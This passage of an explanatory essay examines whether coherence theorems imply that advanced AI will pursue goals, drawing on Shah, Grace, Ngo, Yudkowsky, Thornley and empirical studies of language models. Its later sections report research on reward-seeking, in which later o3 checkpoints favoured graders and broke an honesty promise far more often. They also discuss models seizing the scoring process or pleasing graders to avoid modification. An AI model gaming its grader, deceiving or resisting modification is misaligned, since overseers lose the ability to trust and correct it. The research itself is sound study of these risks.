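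But the result depends on giving the earlier steps no value. Suppose the agent earns 1 point every time it keeps its slice, and at the end gets 0.5 for onion, 0.2 for pineapple and 0 for mushroom. Swapping mushroom for onion gains at most 0.5 and loses 1, so the agent should always keep its slice, even though some slices are worth more than others. Large enough rewards at earlier steps can make any policy optimal, as in Shah's construction. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence is a real constraint on agents that act now to influence something far in the future. They compare it to an electric field, which can take any shape if we can put charges anywhere, but obeys strict rules in the empty space away from the charges.

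Many agents care about how they reach a goal as well as whether they reach it. A reader of a related post by Wentworth gave the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to always act with honour. The theorem doesn't apply to Bob because he also values what he does on the way to his goal.

The theorem avoids some of Ngo's problems by assumption and doesn't solve others. It exempts an agent that is indifferent to everything, and applying it requires knowing the agent's whole policy. If we see an agent start with onion and keep it, we learn only that onion may be its favourite. To detect incoherence, we would need to know what it would have done with the other two slices. The proof also fails in a POMDP, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge, because an agent that can't inspect the other slices might keep its own if it suspects that they have gone off. Finally, the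 theorem assumes that the agent cares about final states, so we can't use it to show whether an AI will.

### Incomplete preferences

The example of the agent that always keeps its slice reveals another assumption, completeness. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that a capable agent could violate completeness by neither preferring one of two outcomes nor being indifferent between them.

In Thornley's example, someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none if we add a dollar to the egg. That person isn't indifferent, because if they were, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and it violates completeness. An agent with gaps between all three pizza toppings could keep whatever slice it had and never end up with one it liked less than another it could have eaten. In the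 toy model, its policy fits only uniform values, but the agent has made no mistake by its own standards.

The usual objection is a money pump. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. It had no preference against either swap, yet it has lost a dollar. Thornley replies that the agent's preferences didn't require either swap. The agent can adopt a rule never to choose anything it likes strictly less than something it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it would keep the album. Thornley shows that this rule protects the agent from every money pump for completeness. The rule also never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from them.

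This is a serious problem for the coherence argument because it remains even after we agree on the outcomes. No utility function represents an agent with preferential gaps, so an agent can avoid dominated strategies without being an expected-utility maximiser. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022, but those for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so the problem extends to them too. But Thornley's argument shows only that advanced agents could have incomplete preferences, not that the ones we build will.

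### Measuring coherence in language models

Language models make some of these problems easier. A researcher can give a model the same prompt thousands of times, and the model returns to the same state each time because it has no memory of its earlier answers. The researcher can also test it in many situations instead of watching a single course of events, and can ask about choices it will never face, as Dreier wanted to ask Maurice.

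In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the preferences of 23 language models over a fixed set of outcomes, written as 500 short texts such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each model two texts at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options and combined the answers to estimate the probability that the model would choose each option over the other.

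They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. This function can't fit a model whose usual preferences are circular, so the test can fail, unlike a test of whether some utility function over trajectories fits.

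The fitted utilities predicted larger models' choices more accurately, and the probability that three outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% for the largest models. Random choice would give 25%, since two of the eight possible patterns of choice among three outcomes are circular. More capable models also valued lotteries closer to the probability-weighted average value of their possible results, even when they had to work out the probabilities themselves, as when comparing a Democratic victory in 2028 with victories by particular candidates.

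Another test resembles the toy theorem. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states, and told the model how likely each starting state was to lead to each final state. They then checked whether the values the model placed on the final states could alone explain how it rated the starting states. For example, if the good final state is worth 1 and the bad one 0, a starting state with a 70% chance of leading to the good one should be worth 0.7. Larger models came closer to this pattern, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities.

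These are good reasons to think that large models' answers have a consistent structure, but the study mostly measured stated preferences. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. Smaller models did so much less often. Even for the largest models, the utilities don't explain many of the answers, and naming a painting is different from acting to save it.

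Combining the two orders also hides one kind of inconsistency. A model that always answered "A" would choose each outcome half the time and look indifferent, although its choice would depend entirely on which outcome was listed first. The researchers treat the order as a framing effect to average out, which is reasonable for measuring what the model values but less so for testing whether its behaviour is coherent.

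Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, seem to have found the opposite, that models often become less coherent as they do harder things. But they measured something else. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0 for a model that makes the same mistake every time to 1 for a model whose mistakes are all inconsistent.

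The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, and the tasks included science questions, general knowledge and software repair. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, but difficulty didn't fully explain the rise, because longer attempts at the same question had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones and about the same accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy.

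A better model can have a higher error-incoherence score. In the software tasks, the researchers recorded which automated tests the model's code passed. Suppose the code faces one test and passes it with probability p. The squared bias is (1 − p)², the variance is p(1 − p), and the total error is 1 − p, so error-incoherence is p. A model that always fails scores 0, while one that passes 90% of the time scores 0.9. As a model gets better at this test, variance makes up more of its remaining error, so its failures look more like accidents.

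Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue the wrong goal consistently. Their results support this for errors on tasks with a known right answer. They acknowledge that the inference might not hold where developers train a model towards a badly specified objective, because the resulting bias could remain after the variance has gone. Their definition of incoherence also requires a right answer to measure errors against, so for open-ended safety questions, which have none, they could report only how much the answers varied.

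The two studies don't contradict each other, and a single agent could pass one test and fail the other. A passenger who took the taxi loop the same way every time would count as perfectly coherent by Hägele and colleagues' measure, because all of the error would be bias and none would be variance. But the circular preferences behind the trip would fail Mazeika and colleagues' test. A model that chose x over y 84% of the time could fit Mazeika and colleagues' utility function perfectly, but in a task where x was correct, the other 16% of its answers would count as variance.

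## Whether training or self-correction makes agents coherent

Once we choose an outcome space, an agent can fail to be coherent over it, but we still need a reason to expect advanced AIs to care about those outcomes. Katja Grace and Yudkowsky each offer one based on how agents develop. Grace argues that an agent whose preferences conflict has reason to resolve the conflict, and Yudkowsky argues that training would remove a preference for cycling through the same states.

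### Preferences inside the agent

In the 2021 essay for AI Impacts, Grace accepts Shah's construction but thinks people conclude too much from it. Shah showed that coherence makes no behaviour impossible, but it could still make some behaviours more likely than others, and that is enough for forecasting.

Grace thinks self-correction makes agents coherent, because coherence depends on an agent's actual preferences and beliefs as well as its behaviour. Suppose Alex is a creature that twitches on the ground. An observer can always say that Alex wanted exactly those twitches. But if Alex has preferences about other things, notices that the twitching doesn't serve them and is able to change, Alex will change, whatever utility function the observer attributes to it.

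In a more realistic example, Assistant-Bot buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts $1 off in return for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes, so the first deal was better. This might still be coherent if Assistant-Bot simply likes talking to the gym's sales bot. But suppose it wants its owner to have money and a good membership, and weighs the two differently each time. It valued the mornings at $2 or more when it upgraded and at $1 or less when it gave them up. It is wasting money it would rather its owner kept, so it has a reason to change how it chooses.

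An agent may not have anything inside it that deserves the name "preferences". Grace responds to this doubt by imagining two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy sitting there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are behaving the same way, but we expect the second couple to settle the argument eventually and drive off.

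Grace also guesses at where self-correction would lead. An agent that will buy or refuse a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls will probably settle on a price of about twelve. It is much less likely to come to care strongly about one exact sequence of trades. It will also waste less and so pursue its aims more forcefully, as a company does when it stops rotating between three chief executives with different plans. If these guesses are right, becoming more coherent usually makes an agent more goal-directed in Shah's sense.

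The red balls are a less convincing example than they look, because the agent could avoid being exploited without settling on a single price. Someone could sell it a red ball for fifteen blue balls and then offer to buy it back for ten. If the agent followed Thornley's rule and refused any option it likes less than one it has already turned down, it would keep the red ball, because ten blue balls are worse than the fifteen it gave up. A reader of Grace's essay made a similar point about money pumps in general, that an agent may find it easier to add a quick fix for one particular pump than to reform all its preferences.

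Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. People still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, so the pressure can't be overwhelming. Grace doubts whether a truly incoherent creature should want to reform by its own standards, but assumes for the sake of argument that it would. An agent that values red balls more on Tuesdays is already coherent, so it has no internal reason to change. Its owner may still want to change it after finding that it has paid $15 for a $13 ball.

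### Health points

Ngo replied that someone has to explain what it means for a real agent to be an expected-utility maximiser before anyone argues about how likely AIs are to become one. Grace suggests in a footnote that something inside an agent might count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This defines preferences by behaviour, so an observer has to infer them from the agent's actions, and Shah's objection still applies. Ngo was sympathetic to the suggestion, because we don't know enough about cognitive science to do much better.

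Ngo compared expected utility to the health points in computer games. A character with 0 health points dies. Someone could prove theorems about a certain class of games, such as that having more health points is always good. People also die if they take too much damage, so something like health points must apply to us. But nobody can say what a person's health points are, so we can't learn much about real health from the theorems. Ngo thinks people who replace "goal-directed" with "expected-utility maximiser" make their arguments look stronger than they are.

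Daniel Kokotajlo defended health points with a hypothetical proof about triage. The proof would show that the best way to decide which patients to treat first gives every patient a number, that patients whose number reaches 0 very probably die, and that a bullet in the thigh lowers anyone's number by about 5. It would take the idea of damage for granted, but it would still be a big step forward in understanding triage.

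Ngo agreed that this would be great for triage, and compared it to the way economists use utilities. But he thought a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would do badly, because health points don't describe cells, tissues or metabolic pathways. Ngo thinks people make the same mistake when they use coherence theorems to reason about designing advanced AI. To understand goals, we need to talk about concepts, instincts and desires, and how each contributes to thinking.

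Adam Shimi, another participant, hoped utility functions could still be useful if restricted to those that make sense as the goals of a thinking system. Ngo answered that symbolic AI, the approach that dominated the field's early decades, had mainly tried to translate a mind's internal concepts into mathematics, and had failed badly. He offered this as a warning and didn't think it was decisive.

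Expected utility theory can help predict whether an agent will throw money away, once we know that the agent wants money. Predicting what an agent will want in a situation nobody has tested depends more on the details of how that agent works. This difficulty is easy to miss in Grace's example of the parked couples, because we already understand what it is for a person to want to climb a mountain, so we can say that two preferences conflict before the car moves. We have no comparable way to find the conflicting parties inside a single artificial mind.

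### Weak goals and strong goals

Grace and Shah disagree less than their titles suggest. Shah accepted that an agent which cares about reasonably simple things does best by valuing them consistently, but disputed that intelligence alone makes an agent care about things. Grace then distinguished between having goals weakly and strongly. An agent that twitches because it has conflicting urges has weak goals, and the pressure towards coherence may lead it to pursue some of them systematically.

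Shah agreed that this step makes sense, though he didn't know how strong the effect would be, but he considered the step from intelligence to weak goals poorly supported. He thought it plausible that a superintelligent expert system, a program that answers questions in a specialised field, wouldn't care about anything. He had similar doubts about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. During this exchange, Grace suggested the word "entail" for Shah's title. Grace's summary of the question, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence "given some minimal initial level of goal-directedness".

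### Training against circles

Yudkowsky's later reply to Shah starts from reinforcement learning, in which a training process scores what an agent does and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scores depend on later results, strategies that keep returning to where they started will score badly. Natural selection shapes animals in the same way, which is why most act in daily life as if they had ranked desires. Yudkowsky thinks training in almost any environment would remove an overwhelming preference for histories full of circular trades, though an agent could in theory have one.

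Suppose a training process starts an agent in San Francisco with $150 and scores it by how much money it has at the end of the day. Staying put scores 150 and the taxi loop scores 0, so training makes the loop rarer. We can still write down a utility function that ranks the loop first, but the process won't produce an agent that maximises it.

Another participant answered that the argument has two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, which needs a supporting reason. The second is that a very capable agent that cares about outcomes will gather resources and resist interference. Shah's point was that the second part isn't enough without the first. The participant considers reinforcement learning a perfectly good reason to believe the first part, and strongly expects powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no theorem guarantees that they will, and the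 participant considers that gap important for anyone trying to make such systems safe.

Shah had already come to think powerful AI was more likely to be goal-directed, because he saw more of a chance that large-scale reinforcement learning would lead to human-level AI. He hadn't expected it to when he wrote the 2018 post.

The condition that the scores depend on later results matters because a training process could instead score each action by whether it matches what a human demonstrator did at that point. That rule would look just like Shah's U, and an agent trained on a demonstrator who took circular taxi rides would learn to take them too. Wentworth and Lorell's toy theorem has the same limit.

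Training can also spread habits that nobody rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that offspring inherit unchanged, the equation gives the change in its average level as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where z is the trait, w is reproductive success and w̄ is the average of w. Suppose half of an agent's answers have some verbal habit, that their success averages 0.6, and that the success of the rest averages 0.4. The covariance is 0.05 and the average success is 0.5, so the habit spreads from 50% of answers to 60%, even if it did nothing to earn the higher scores. In a simulation where reward depended only on an action's quality, traits that went along with quality became more common and traits that went against it became rarer. A trait that no action displayed could do neither. So a harmless sort of circling could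 survive training, or even spread, if it happened to accompany good work.

### What trained models seem to care about

If reinforcement learning does make models care about something, it may not be what their developers intended. A model might learn to aim for high scores from its grader, the automated process that evaluates its answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves just like one that cares about the task.

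To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their graders. They wrote thousands of fake articles, memos and transcripts and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of code and that users prefer another. The other copy learned the reverse. If R is how often a copy uses the first style, the gap

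R(grader likes it, users don't) − R(users like it, grader doesn't)

is positive when the model sides with its grader. (The researchers mostly reported the difference in log-odds, which is easier to compare when one style is already very common.)

The method depends on the two authorities wanting conflicting things. In an early version, the researchers taught models only what one authority wanted. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. After the researchers taught models that the authorities disagreed, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models was trying to please in short programming tasks.

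They then tested copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different stages of its training. These copies had received no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later copies sided with the grader more than the earlier ones, although the trend was stronger in some tests than others. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and leadership, the results changed much less.

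The clearest case is a task that the model can finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. An earlier copy broke the promise 40% of the time if, according to the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it rewarded honesty. For a late copy, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

This design partly answers Ngo's argument about priors. Someone who only watches an agent can explain any behaviour by inventing a strange belief for it, such as that ten laps of the taxi loop will win it $10,000. Højmark and colleagues supplied the belief themselves, so they were less free to invent one afterwards. But this relied on the models absorbing the belief, and in some tests they often failed to recall what they had been taught through the documents.

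The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the forum user vigji (2026) repeated the experiment as a course project on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear. The two models were trained differently, so the original result could still hold for o3.

More varied training might make the effect stronger. Training in one environment reinforces a trick that works only there, while working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all of them. *Physics of RL* gives a toy model of this, in which reward-seeking can win out even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo's researchers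 tested the framework on several kinds of training, and say that such measurements provide a common basis for comparing and testing the qualitative arguments that now dominate the discussion. Yudkowsky's claim that training would eliminate a preference for going in circles is one such argument.

### Is a high score an outcome?

The o3 results support part one of the argument only if aiming for a high score is a way of caring about outcomes in the world, which depends on what exactly the model is aiming for.

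A model might care only about the score for its current answer. It would then resemble Shah's agent, which earns a point for the right action at each step and has no reason to protect its future points. A model that wanted the highest total score over its whole existence, however, might gain by taking control of the scoring process. Shah had said that many familiar worries about AI are about systems like this, which maximise total reward however they get it, and that AI systems don't seem to have to be built that way. A model could also want something other than a high score and please its grader so that nobody modifies it.

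All of these models might break the promise in Højmark and colleagues' test. The researchers say their definition of reward-seeking covers models that seek approval for its own sake and models that seek it as a means to something else. They also treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in one setting but not another, so a result about coding tasks needn't apply to ordinary conversation.

A reward-seeker would not necessarily avoid going in circles either. If it believed that its grader gave full marks for completing the taxi loop, it would take all three rides. Yudkowsky's prediction therefore depends on what graders reward, which depends on developers and the tests they write. Developers usually want their systems to get things done, so the prediction is probably right about wasted money. But it leaves open what a reward-seeker will do when no grader is present.

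### Ngo's later exchange with Yudkowsky

Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the link between intelligence and goals in September 2021. Ngo suggested that an AI trained mainly to make predictions might understand the world better than people do but lack much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals. An AI trained to prove theorems, for instance, could become far better than any human mathematician without wanting anything to happen in the real world.

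Yudkowsky replied that hard problems have more in common than they seem to. Solving one means searching for something that leads to a result with a high score, whether the result is a proof or a change in the world. He compared finding proofs and finding ways to change the world to driving red and blue cars, where a process that produces a good driver of one will also produce a good driver of the other. But he allowed that a fairly shallow system might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by memorising a huge number of patterns.

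Ngo took GPT-3 as evidence for his view because it could do some reasoning without being much of an agent. He said he would be significantly less optimistic if language models had learned to reason only after training on tasks in complex reinforcement learning environments. GPT-3 needed no such training, but Højmark and colleagues note that developers have since scaled up reinforcement learning massively. That makes GPT-3 a less reassuring example than it was in 2021.

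This argument about problem-solving doesn't use the VNM axioms, and Ngo wanted to know what utility theory itself could predict in advance. In the discussion after the conversations, he found one example of such a prediction very useful. He thought that collecting more would be among the most promising ways to close the gap between Yudkowsky's understanding of these ideas and most other people's. This position is softer than his in 2019, when he recommended giving up formal coherence as a predictor of behaviour.

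In the same discussion, Wentworth warned against treating coherence and the pursuit of outcomes as the same thing. He expects systems that pursue outcomes to end up roughly coherent, but an agent with plenty of resources can reach its goal without using them efficiently. A traveller with a million dollars can waste $150 on a circular taxi ride and still reach their destination. Ngo thought Yudkowsky would see such a traveller as a distorted version of some deeper idea, closely tied to expected utility. Wentworth knew of no good mathematical definition of that idea.
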